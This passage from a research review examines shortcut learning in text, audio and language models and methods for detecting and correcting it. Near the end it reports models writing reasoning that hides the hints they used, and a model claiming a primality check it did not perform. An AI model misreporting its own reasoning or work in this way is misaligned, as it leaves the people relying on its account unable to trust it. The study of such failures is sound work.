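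To test released models, the researchers used FlanV2, a set of instructions that combines questions from many datasets with fixed templates. They tried each question with several templates and counted those that led to a right answer as familiar for that question and the rest as unfamiliar. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On a sentiment task, accuracy fell from 85% with familiar templates to 48% with unfamiliar ones for OLMo-2-7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

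These gaps are weak evidence of a grammatical shortcut, because the groups depend on the models' own successes and failures. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason will probably do worse on a reworded template if it failed with the original. GPT-4o-mini's scores are all multiples of 1/8 with familiar templates and 1/9 with unfamiliar ones, so the two groups may have contained only eight and nine prompts.

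Of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the data, and Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative. Even OLMo-2-7B doesn't quite fit their description of a grammatical shortcut, in which accuracy stays high when antonyms or random words destroy the meaning. On familiar templates, its accuracy was 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. A shortcut based on particular words would explain this at least as well.

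### How much of a cue it takes

Planting a cue lets researchers vary its strength and see whether the model's reliance on it changes. Zhou and colleagues multiplied all the cue's probabilities by 0.8 or 0.6 before training, and the performance gap between aligned and conflicting examples narrowed in most cases. They also used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. With a weaker cue, the estimated contribution of "honestly" to BERT's five-star predictions fell from 1.58 to 0.53.

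The multiplier changes how often "honestly" appears and how much its absence indicates about the rating, but not what its presence indicates. If the ratings are equally common, 40% of the reviews that contain the word have five stars and none have one star, whether the multiplier is 1 or 0.6. Among the reviews without it, 40% have one star when the multiplier is 1, compared with 29% when it is 0.6. BERT evidently responded to these differences, and not only to how reliable the word was when present.

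A cue that is rare in a prompt can be as effective as a common one. In Tang and colleagues' eight-example prompts, the trigger did more damage when it appeared in one example than when it appeared in all four examples with the target label. In both cases, the trigger never appeared with the other label, so the prompt contained no counterexamples.

The effect of a planted cue can also be small. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) covers Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, with planted cues at ratios of 10% and 90%. On one instruction-following task, average accuracy after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, fell from 40.1% at the 10% ratio to 37.1% at the 90% ratio. The largest model lost 4.2 points and the smallest 1.6. Differences of this size could be due to chance. On another task, most of the models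 scored close to zero at both ratios, so the cue could hardly lower their accuracy.

None of these experiments varies the number of exceptions while keeping the cue equally common, although the theory predicts that exceptions matter a great deal. The best evidence from text comes from retraining BERT with HANS-style examples, which ended the model's reliance on word overlap for the constructions it saw in training. But the retraining added tens of thousands of examples at once, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough.

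Planted cues are also cleaner than most natural ones. "Honestly" had no connection with anything else in the Yelp reviews, and at full strength it never appeared in a one-star review. A natural cue such as "not" has exceptions and is often part of the real evidence. Planting a cue can prove that a model can learn a particular shortcut, but the size of the resulting drop is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary data.

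### Giving the exceptions more weight

If a lack of exceptions leads a model to a shortcut, an obvious remedy is to make the existing exceptions count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a small group of conflicting examples hardly matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 training examples are aligned and 10 are conflicting, and that training could end with either of two models:

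| Model | Loss, aligned | Loss, conflicting | Ordinary average | Average with each conflicting example counted nine times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| Uses the core feature | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model that follows the cue has an unweighted average loss of (90 × 0.10 + 10 × 3.00) / 100 = 0.39, so training selects it. If each conflicting example counts nine times, both groups have the same total weight and this model's average loss rises to (90 × 0.10 + 90 × 3.00) / 180 = 1.55. Training then selects the model that uses the core feature. In this example, any weight above about 1.24 changes which model is selected. The reweighted model is slightly worse on the original mix of examples, so improving performance on the worst group can lower average performance.

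Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to reduce the loss of its worst-performing group instead of the average loss. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, each combination of label and cue forms a group. In the invented example, the worst-group loss is 3.00 with the shortcut and 0.45 with the core feature, so group DRO would favour the core feature. To form the groups, researchers need to know the cue and label every training example for it.

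Just Train Twice doesn't need these labels for training. It first trains an ordinary model and collects the examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, counting those examples several times. This works if the first model learned the shortcut before the core feature, because its errors will then be mostly examples where the two conflict.

Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, a linear classifier. The new classifier is trained on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the network already represents the core feature and that only the last layer gives it too little weight.

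LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the assumptions behind Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting still lack a theoretical justification. Their XOR network learned the shortcut first, as Just Train Twice requires. But retraining the last layer, as Deep Feature Reweighting does, could have helped only if the training data contained enough examples that broke the shortcut, because otherwise the network hardly learned the core feature.

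Groups in real datasets can be much more unequal than 90 to 10. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the group sizes for a standard training split of MNLI, with negation words in the hypothesis as the cue. Of the 14,671 hypotheses with a negation, 11,158 are contradictions, and the other two labels have 1,521 and 1,992. A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis has a negation is therefore right for 76% of these hypotheses. If all six groups of label and cue had equal weight, it would be right for a third of them, the same as chance.

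To reach that balance, each example in the smallest group must be weighted about 44 times as heavily as one in the largest. The groups could instead be made equal by discarding examples, but this would leave only 9,126 of the 206,175. That is very little for fine-tuning a whole network, though it may be enough to train a single linear layer.

These sizes also show a weakness of Just Train Twice. The two rare groups together have 3,513 examples. If 5% of all labels were wrong, about 10,300 examples would be mislabelled, and most of those would also count as errors for a first model that had learned the general pattern. The second model would then give extra weight to nearly three mislabelled examples for every real exception. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same general criticism of methods that use errors or losses to find exceptions, since both can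 reflect noisy labels or difficult examples.

### Finding the groups automatically

Much recent work tries to obtain the groups without human labeling. In *UNMASK*, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as small programs, such as a test for a certain word. *UNMASK* keeps only patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and another language model checks the edit. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, *UNMASK* counts the pattern as a cue that the classifier uses.

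By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MNLI and RoBERTa relied on six. BERT used some cues for contradiction that had no effect on RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. In film reviews, the statistical tests detected patterns, but the edits didn't show that the classifier used any of them, and retraining to remove them didn't help.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to form groups for last-layer retraining. On HANS, accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points. On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as last-layer retraining with human group labels. This is close to the best margin-control result on that dataset, but the comparison is rough because the models and settings differ.

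Li and colleagues look for exceptions in the vectors of several pretrained networks, because a cue that is hard to see in one network's output may be clearer in another's. Their method, CHORD, works in four steps:

1. In each network's output, it finds the examples that lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own.
2. In the output of the model under repair, it shrinks the dimensions in which these outliers differ from the rest of their class.
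3. It selects the outliers that now lie closest to their own class, since the suspected cue probably caused their displacement.
4. It retrains the last layer, drawing half of each batch from the selected examples.

They tested CHORD on images, text and speech, and report higher worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks than the other methods that use no information about the cue. CHORD still assumes that the frozen network contains the core feature, and it needs conflicting examples in the training data to supply the outliers.

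A method said to need no group labels may still use them in validation, where researchers choose its settings. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) separates methods that use the labels only in validation from those that use them in training. Even when the labels are used only in validation, somebody must name the cue in advance, and the method may perform worse without them, as Puli and colleagues found for margin control.

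### When removing one cue strengthens another

Zhou and colleagues tested their planted cues on three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none resisted all of the cues. The performance of AFR, which retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on underrepresented examples, dropped less than ordinary BERT's in only six of the twelve cases. With "honestly" as the cue in Yelp reviews, AFR's F1-score fell by 30.9 points, compared with 31.0 for ordinary BERT. One reason may be that, with the cue at full strength, the training data contained no one-star reviews with the word and no five-star reviews without it, so AFR had no such examples to give more weight.

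Another method, A2R, selects the sentences that seem to justify the label and ignores the rest. On Yelp, it lost 0.4 points when the cue was a country or city and 36.2 points when the cue was the author's style. The model could leave out the place name because it was in a separate sentence, but the style was in every sentence.

Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another, as Li and colleagues note from earlier work. This could happen with the MNLI groups, where the smallest has 1,521 examples, or 0.7% of the data, but equal weighting gives it 17% of the influence on training. If many of those examples happen to share a second incidental cue, such as an unusual length or a common phrase, reweighting makes that cue far more important too. Extra training on HANS-style examples had a similar side effect when it led BERT to label passives "not implied". A higher score on the groups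 used in training doesn't show that a model has stopped taking shortcuts, so researchers also need to test the retrained model on cues they didn't use to form the groups.

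## Inspecting how the model reached its answer

Controlled tests and training experiments can only find a shortcut that somebody already suspects. To find others, researchers look at which parts of the input affect a model's answer, what its internal vectors contain, and what happens when they change those vectors. If a model writes out its reasoning, they can also use that text as evidence, though it may not match the computation behind the answer.

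### Attribution, probing and intervention

Attribution measures how much each part of an input affected the output. The simplest method deletes one part at a time. Suppose an NLI model reads "The dog is asleep" and "The dog is not asleep" and gives "contradiction" a probability of 95%. Without the "not", the probability drops to 5%, so the word gets an attribution of 90 points. But deleting "not" also changes the right answer, so a model that understands both sentences would produce the same 90 points as one that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not". Researchers can therefore use attribution to find which words affected the output, but not to determine which rule the model applied to them.

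A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a suspected cue, such as the recording room, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the cue, but later layers may not use it. In the SUPERB benchmark, classifiers identified the speaker and the speaker's emotion from the same frozen network. Their success doesn't show that the emotion classifier relies on the speaker's identity.

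In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model, leave the input alone and watch the answer. One kind removes a direction from an internal vector. If v is the vector and u is a direction of length 1 that carries the cue, the new vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u,

where v · u measures how far v points along u. Take v = (3, 4) and suppose the first number carries the cue, so that u = (1, 0) and v′ = (0, 4). If the next layer adds the two numbers and answers "yes" when the total exceeds 5, the total falls from 7 to 4 and the answer changes. If the next layer looks only at the second number, the answer stays the same. A probe could read the cue from v in both cases, so only the intervention distinguishes a model that uses the cue from one that merely stores it.

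*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be a claim that a test could disprove. It cites earlier criticism that heatmaps of a model's attention often help researchers build intuitions without giving them such a claim.

Even an intervention may not reveal which cue a model is using. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". If all the doctors in the researchers' examples are men and all the men are doctors, the researchers can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would be a sign of gender bias. To find out, they need sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors, just as they need conflicting examples to test a whole model.

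The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few components from a large set. Ideally, each component stands for one concept. Lee and colleagues report that changing a component often affects several behaviours at once, and that the effect can vary between inputs. For example, one component's link to refusing requests in chat-style text didn't carry over to ordinary web text. So a successful intervention shows that the model used the component on the inputs tested, but researchers need separate evidence that they have named it correctly.

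### Cues written as true-or-false rules

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to form groups for retraining, searches for cues in text without a list of suspects. On MNLI, it works in five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads a sample of 5,000 training examples in batches and writes each pattern as a one-line program that is true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
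2. **Repair and merge.** A second language model checks that each program matches its description, and the first rewrites those that don't. After merging near-duplicates, 172 remained.
3. **Test the data.** Of the rules that passed the statistical tests, the system kept the ten that scored best on the strength of the association with a label, how often the rule applied and how well it predicted the label.
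4. **Screen the classifier.** On examples where the rule is true but its associated label is wrong, the system checks whether the classifier still predicts that label unusually often.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the rule becomes false and the right label stays the same. The cue counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by a statistically significant amount of more than 3 percentage points on average.

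One rule checked whether the premise and hypothesis shared more than two words, a cue for "implied". Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that label by 15.0 points. A hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as the premise was a cue for "neutral", and removing this length difference lowered that label's probability by 11.1 points. Negation in the hypothesis was a cue for "contradiction", and removing it lowered that label's probability by 7.9 points. Researchers had already found similar cues, so the MNLI results test the method rather than identify new ones.

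The rule with the strongest correlation failed the last step for both BERT and RoBERTa. It matched pairs with words such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But the edits lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as for negation. The rule applied to only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish the effect.

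UNMASK's advantage over simpler searches is clearer on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments. When single words were ranked by their association with the labels, the top ten were all insults. UNMASK found rules covering six of the eight demographic attributes that human annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female". When the researchers used these rules to form groups for retraining the last layer, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 3.65 points higher than with the best simpler search.

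On this dataset, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is good evidence of toxicity, and a comment without it may no longer be toxic. The editing step can confirm that a classifier uses a cue, but someone who understands the task still has to decide whether the cue is spurious.

The edits seem fairly reliable, since 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the right label in a human check. When several cues occur in the same example, the editor removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each contributes. UNMASK can also find only shortcuts that a short program can express. It would miss most shortcuts based on topic or writing style, although style was among the strongest planted cues for the Llama models.

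### Naming the sounds a classifier reacts to

A sound classifier's cues have no ready-made names, so the pipeline in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* produces descriptions of them:

1. It cuts a recording into slices of 100 milliseconds, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes.
2. It trains a random forest to predict that output from which slices were silent. The slices that help most with the prediction get the highest importance.
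3. It keeps roughly the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest.
4. Six audio language models describe what they hear in the remaining sound.
5. For each of the six, a text language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings from one class and picks five concepts that recur there but not in other classes.
6. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

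The researchers tested the pipeline on classifiers for five kinds of sound. For each kind, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target with an accompanying sound and another on recordings without it. The table shows how well the first classifier in each pair did on new recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The score is the average of its accuracy on the target and on everything else, so guessing would get 50%.

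| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Matching concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter", 5 of 6 models |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech", 5 of 6 |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking", 4 of 6 |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound", 3 of 6 |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

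The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so the researchers concluded that these classifiers had learned a shortcut. But the two conditions used different recordings, and one set may have been harder. The classifier trained without wind also scored 8 points higher on windy bird recordings than on windless ones, so about half of the 18-point drop for birds may not come from a shortcut. For liquids, the equivalent classifier scored the same in both conditions, which makes the 27-point drop much stronger evidence of a shortcut.

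The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts precisely. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", which is too vague, although a person could listen to the selected moments and recognise it. One audio model, Audio Flamingo Next, named the wind, but the pipeline discarded its answer because too few of the other models agreed.

The researchers report no false alarms for the dog classifier or for the five trained without an accompanying sound. But the recordings used to explain those five apparently didn't contain the accompanying sound, so the pipeline had little chance to name it by mistake. A harder test would run the applause classifier trained without laughter on recordings that contain laughter, and check that the pipeline doesn't list laughter as a reason for the classifier's predictions. Applause and laughter often overlap, and a slice of sound contains everything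 audible at that moment, including sounds that don't affect the classifier's output.

The definition of a false alarm also covers only the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline returned "Beep", "Crowd noise" and "Explosion" as well as "Applause". The researchers think that the beeps were fragments of music, since half of the 30 recordings had music-related tags, and that the audio models mistook dense applause for an explosion. They see "Crowd noise" and "Beep" as a sign that the pipeline can find shortcuts nobody planted, but they didn't test whether the classifier used either sound. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier would have to check each of these concepts with a controlled test.

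### Erasing a cue and steering an answer

Once researchers have found a cue, they can try to stop the model from using it. Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase the directions that carried confirmed cues in the internal vectors of BERT and RoBERTa. On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

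The results may differ between the datasets because the cues are also legitimate evidence in NLI. A classifier can usually judge whether a comment is abusive without information about which religion it mentions, but it needs information about negations and shared words to compare two sentences. The drop in performance on MNLI shows that BERT was using the erased information, but some of that use may have been legitimate.

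In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) correct a model's answers without knowing the cue. They gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Each question had a male and a female version that differed in one word, while the summary stayed the same. The answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout, 53.5% for hypertension and 25.1% overall, so the word affected the answer. Testing an equally small change unrelated to gender would help to show how much of this effect was due to gender and how much to answers that almost any small change could have flipped.

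Their method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers, as if the model had to answer there. At each layer, this gives a margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The method compares the margin at an early layer with the one at the last layer:

- If both favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a threshold, it pushes the output further towards that answer.
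- If both favour "yes" but the margin has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no".
- In all other cases, including when the two layers disagree, it leaves the answer alone.

At the usual strength, the method adds the early margin to the final one or subtracts it, depending on how much the margin grew. In an invented example, the margin grows from 1 to 3, so the method adds the two and gets 4. If the margin grows only from 2.0 to 2.2, the increase of 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method subtracts the early margin and leaves 0.2.

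The method corrected 17.7% of the model's wrong answers and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because the model was right far more often than wrong, these rates and the reported net gain of 201 correct answers imply roughly 400 corrections and 200 new errors among some 17,000 answers. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. It rose for two diseases.

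The corrections tended to fix errors that depended on gender. Sakib and colleagues fixed 19.8% of the errors that occurred with only one version of the question, compared with 4.9% of those that occurred with both. A uniform push towards the right answer corrected the two kinds at similar rates, 13.7% and 14.8%, which suggests that the first kind was not just easier to fix.

The method reads the model's internal layers but changes only the final scores for "yes" and "no", so it doesn't show which components encode the patient's gender. Another method, FairSteer, uses probes to detect biased vectors inside the model and adds a correction to them. FairSteer gives more information about where the shortcut is, but its net gain on the same subset of the notes was 19 answers, compared with 146 for the method that adjusts only the scores.

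### Right answers by unintended methods

When a model writes out a solution, a reader can check how the model reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers to science and mathematics problems that came from guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They call a solution "solution hacking" if the guess, search or recalled formula replaces an essential step, bypasses the ability being tested and doesn't independently establish the answer. A solution that merely uses a different method from the official one doesn't count.

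Three language models judged the solutions by majority vote. They saw neither the official answer nor whether the solution was correct. No model judged its own work, so a solution written by one of the three counted as flagged only if both of the others flagged it.

The judges flagged 2.2% of 603 solutions to textbook problems. In a separate set of 3,528 solutions by eleven models, they flagged 28.3% of the solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Weaker models account for part of the increase. When only the strongest current version of each model family is counted, the rates fall to 16.1% and 26.3%.

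These figures include solutions with wrong answers. On the harder problems, GPT-4.1 had the largest share of its correct answers flagged, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, at 8.2%. Counting only unflagged correct answers would lower Gemini's accuracy from 44.0% to 40.4% and GPT-4.1's from 10.1% to 5.7%.

To check the judges, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The judges agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed about 65% of the time, because the experts labelled about 65% of the solutions clean. By the experts' labels, the judges flagged 61% of the shortcut solutions and 17% of the clean ones, so about a third of their flags were wrong.

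Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the judges missed more shortcut solutions than they wrongly flagged. But this depends on how common such solutions are. If p is their true share and the error rates stay the same, then

flagged share = 0.61p + 0.17(1 − p).

The flagged share equals the true share, p, when p is about 30%. The judges undercount when p is higher and overcount when it is lower. At a flagged share of 8.2%, all the flags could be mistakes. The judges' error rates clearly vary, since they flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions, and the experts' sample deliberately contained many suspicious solutions. The flagged share is plausibly a lower bound on p for the hardest problems, but the evidence doesn't establish this for the models with the fewest flags.

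The researchers also told three of the models to derive their answers rigorously or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest version, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and unflagged fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost accuracy had come from flagged solutions that the models couldn't replace with a proper derivation. On contest mathematics, another version of the instruction raised the correct and unflagged share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models sometimes had a sound method available and hadn't used it.

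### Is searching for six primes a failure?

In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes given their product, a 32-digit number N. It took the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, and concluded that the primes must be close to it. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until one product equalled N.

This method works because the sixth root of N is the geometric mean of the six primes, so some are smaller than it and some are larger. Primes of this size are about 12 apart on average, so six in a row usually span about 60. The range contains seven primes: 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177, 200,183 and 200,191. That leaves two possible runs of six, and only the first has a mean of about 200,162.3.

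Ren and colleagues object that the search replaced the intended number-theoretic derivation and that the model checked only that its candidate matched the product. For this problem, however, a match is a complete proof, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues' criteria also allow a solver to test candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. They don't describe the derivation they had in mind, so it is unclear what ability the model bypassed.

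*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which the next step and the stopping point both depend on what the search has found so far. The model's search would count as reasoning under this definition, because the model chose its range from N and stopped when the product matched. But a model that tries remembered answers until one seems to fit is also searching, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check whether the steps are valid, as they are here.

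Other flagged solutions are much weaker. One model was asked for a formula for a sequence that began 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that each term was its position multiplied by about 1.618 and rounded down, then checked that this fitted the terms it had calculated. The guess was right, but many other formulas fit the same terms, so the check could not prove that the formula held for the rest of the sequence.

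Both solutions differ from the shortcuts that BERT learned from MNLI. BERT's word-overlap rule came from a correlation in its training data and fails when that correlation changes. The prime search doesn't depend on an incidental cue and would work just as well on another product of six consecutive primes. Guessing a formula is risky, but the model can abandon that strategy when the instructions ask for a proof. Guessing can also rely on a learned correlation, for example when a model picks an answer because similar questions in its training data usually had that answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that training models with rewards for correct final answers encourages guessing and checking, but they haven't tested this.

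### Does the written reasoning show the computation?

A written solution is good evidence of a model's method only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One way to test this is to add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites two such results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models could follow a biased pattern while writing reasoning that seemed independent of it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the LISTEN benchmark) found that reasoning models mentioned using a hint in only 1–20% of cases. By contrast, the reasoning models that Balepur and colleagues tested on answer options alone passed a check for whether they mentioned planted cues. The results may depend on the model and the kind of cue.

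Basu and Chakraborty tested the reasoning of 16 models, four of which appear in the table. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed, then gave the model each sentence alone and checked whether it recovered the answer.

| Model | Film reviews: answer changes without a sentence | Film reviews: one sentence is enough | Mathematics: answer changes without a sentence | Mathematics: one sentence is enough |
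|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that o4-mini's reasoning is genuine and that GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews is decorative, but the data support a weaker conclusion. If two sentences make the same point, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. DeepSeek-V3.2's mathematics accuracy was 55 points higher with written reasoning than without it, yet removing a single sentence rarely changed its answer.

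An experiment with artificial reviews also points to redundancy. Removing a sentence of Claude Opus's reasoning changed its answer in 3% of cases when the review contained one clear cue, and in 35% when the review mixed praise and criticism. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 8% and 28%. The test seems to measure whether a model can reach the same answer without the removed sentence, not whether it originally used that sentence.

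The o4-mini result is also questionable because a model that guessed whether a film review was positive or negative would recover the answer from a single sentence about half the time, while o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. This suggests that o4-mini usually gave no usable answer to the shortened prompt. If the same thing happened when the researchers removed a sentence, the 88.3% doesn't show that every sentence mattered.

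In theory, written steps should matter more in some tasks than in others. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, but it can judge a simple film review before writing anything. Consistent with this account, removing a sentence from DeepSeek-R1-70B's written reasoning changed its answers far more often in mathematics than in film reviews.

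Even in mathematics, a model can describe work it didn't do. In one solution examined by Ren and colleagues, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, and the expert found the error only by doing the arithmetic. The six primes have the right product, but this doesn't show whether the model tested every odd number in its range.

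## Results on new datasets, new speakers and systems in use

Many things change at once when a model is tested on new users or a new dataset, so a lower score can have several causes. In a large British study of COVID-19 screening by voice, the researchers knew enough about each participant to separate some of these causes.

### Listening for COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers up to July 2022 that supported the idea, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

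Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in England between March 2021 and March 2022. All had taken a PCR test, and 23,514 were infected. The volunteers used their own phones or computers to record coughs, three sharp breaths out and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea".

The volunteers came from two programmes. REACT tested a random sample of England's patient register, whatever their health. NHS Test and Trace mostly tested people who had reported symptoms, and a larger share of its volunteers were infected. Combining the two produced this mix:

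| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Any symptom | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptom | 1.3% | 47.8% |

A rule that labels anyone with a symptom as infected is right for 81.2% of these people. It correctly identifies 96% of the infected and 73% of the uninfected. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of those two rates, here about 0.85. The researchers assume that in a random sample of the population with 2% infected, the same rule would correctly identify 65% of the infected and 80% of the uninfected, for an AUC of 0.73. Recruitment therefore strengthened an association between symptoms and infection that also exists outside the study.

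The best classifier was a transformer pretrained on more than two million audio clips and fine-tuned on the recorded sentence, with silences removed. On a random split with no participant in both the training and test data, its AUC was 0.846, no better than the symptom rule's 0.85.

The researchers then built a matched test set. They grouped people by recruitment programme, gender, ten-year age band and six yes-or-no health items, and took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, for a total of 907 infected and 907 uninfected. On this test set, symptoms alone gave an AUC of 0.50, and a classifier trained on unmatched data had an AUC of 0.619. Matching the training data too raised the classifier's AUC only to 0.635, although it also reduced the training set from 25,897 people to 5,198.

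Even the remaining AUC of 0.62 may not come from the infection itself. The six items balanced between the groups were cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all. The questionnaire also covered fatigue, headache and fever, which the researchers didn't balance separately, so a tired voice could still have been a cue. In one check, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. The replacement recordings can't contain any effect of the virus, so some other difference between the groups must have remained. Coppock and colleagues call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

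### The symptom checklist

A cough is a real symptom of COVID-19, so whether a classifier that relies on coughs is taking a shortcut depends on the task. Coppock and colleagues were looking for a sound that the disease causes but that people can't notice themselves, because people can report the symptoms they do notice in a questionnaire. An audible cough is a shortcut for that task, but it is legitimate evidence if the task is just to find infected people, even though the training data made it seem more predictive than it is.

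Their comparison with a checklist avoids this dispute because it tests which tool works better. They drew a test set to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and in 10%, 20% or 30% of uninfected people. The checklist model used symptoms and background information such as age, gender and smoking.

| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio | Checklist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
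| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The checklist outperformed the audio classifier in every case. The gap was wider on another team's dataset, where the checklist had an AUC of 0.81 and the audio classifier had 0.68. But adding audio to the checklist raised the AUC by about 0.03, a statistically significant gain, so the study's title slightly overstates its results. The extra information in the audio could reflect the infection itself, a symptom people failed to report or another difference between the groups.

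Whether 0.03 is worth having depends on what happens after a test. In a simplified version of the researchers' formula, where a missed infection costs nothing extra,

benefit per test = π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε.

Here π is the share of people infected, sensitivity is the share of infected people the test catches, and specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears. R is the number of infections prevented when an infected person isolates, and ε is the harm of isolating any one person, in the same units. With π = 2%, sensitivity 65%, specificity 80%, R = 1 and ε = 0.02, a thousand tests using the rule that relies on any symptom have a net benefit of about 9 prevented infections. If ε is 0.2 instead, they do net harm equal to about 29 infections, because so many uninfected people isolate. Across the settings Coppock and colleagues tried, the combined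 model was sometimes better than the checklist alone and sometimes worse.

### Four causes of a drop

A classifier can do worse on new data for at least four reasons, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Cause | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Callers use bad telephone lines | Apply the same distortion to the old test recordings |
| Different labelling | One dataset labels irony, another sarcasm | Have the same people relabel samples from both |
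| Harder items | A new clinic sees only mild cases | Compare cases of similar severity |
| Lost shortcut | Patients and controls now share a microphone | Score aligned and conflicting examples separately |

The COVID-19 study allows such a check because the researchers varied recruitment time and matching separately. The table gives the AUC of one classifier, trained once, on four test sets.

| Test participants | As recruited | Matched |
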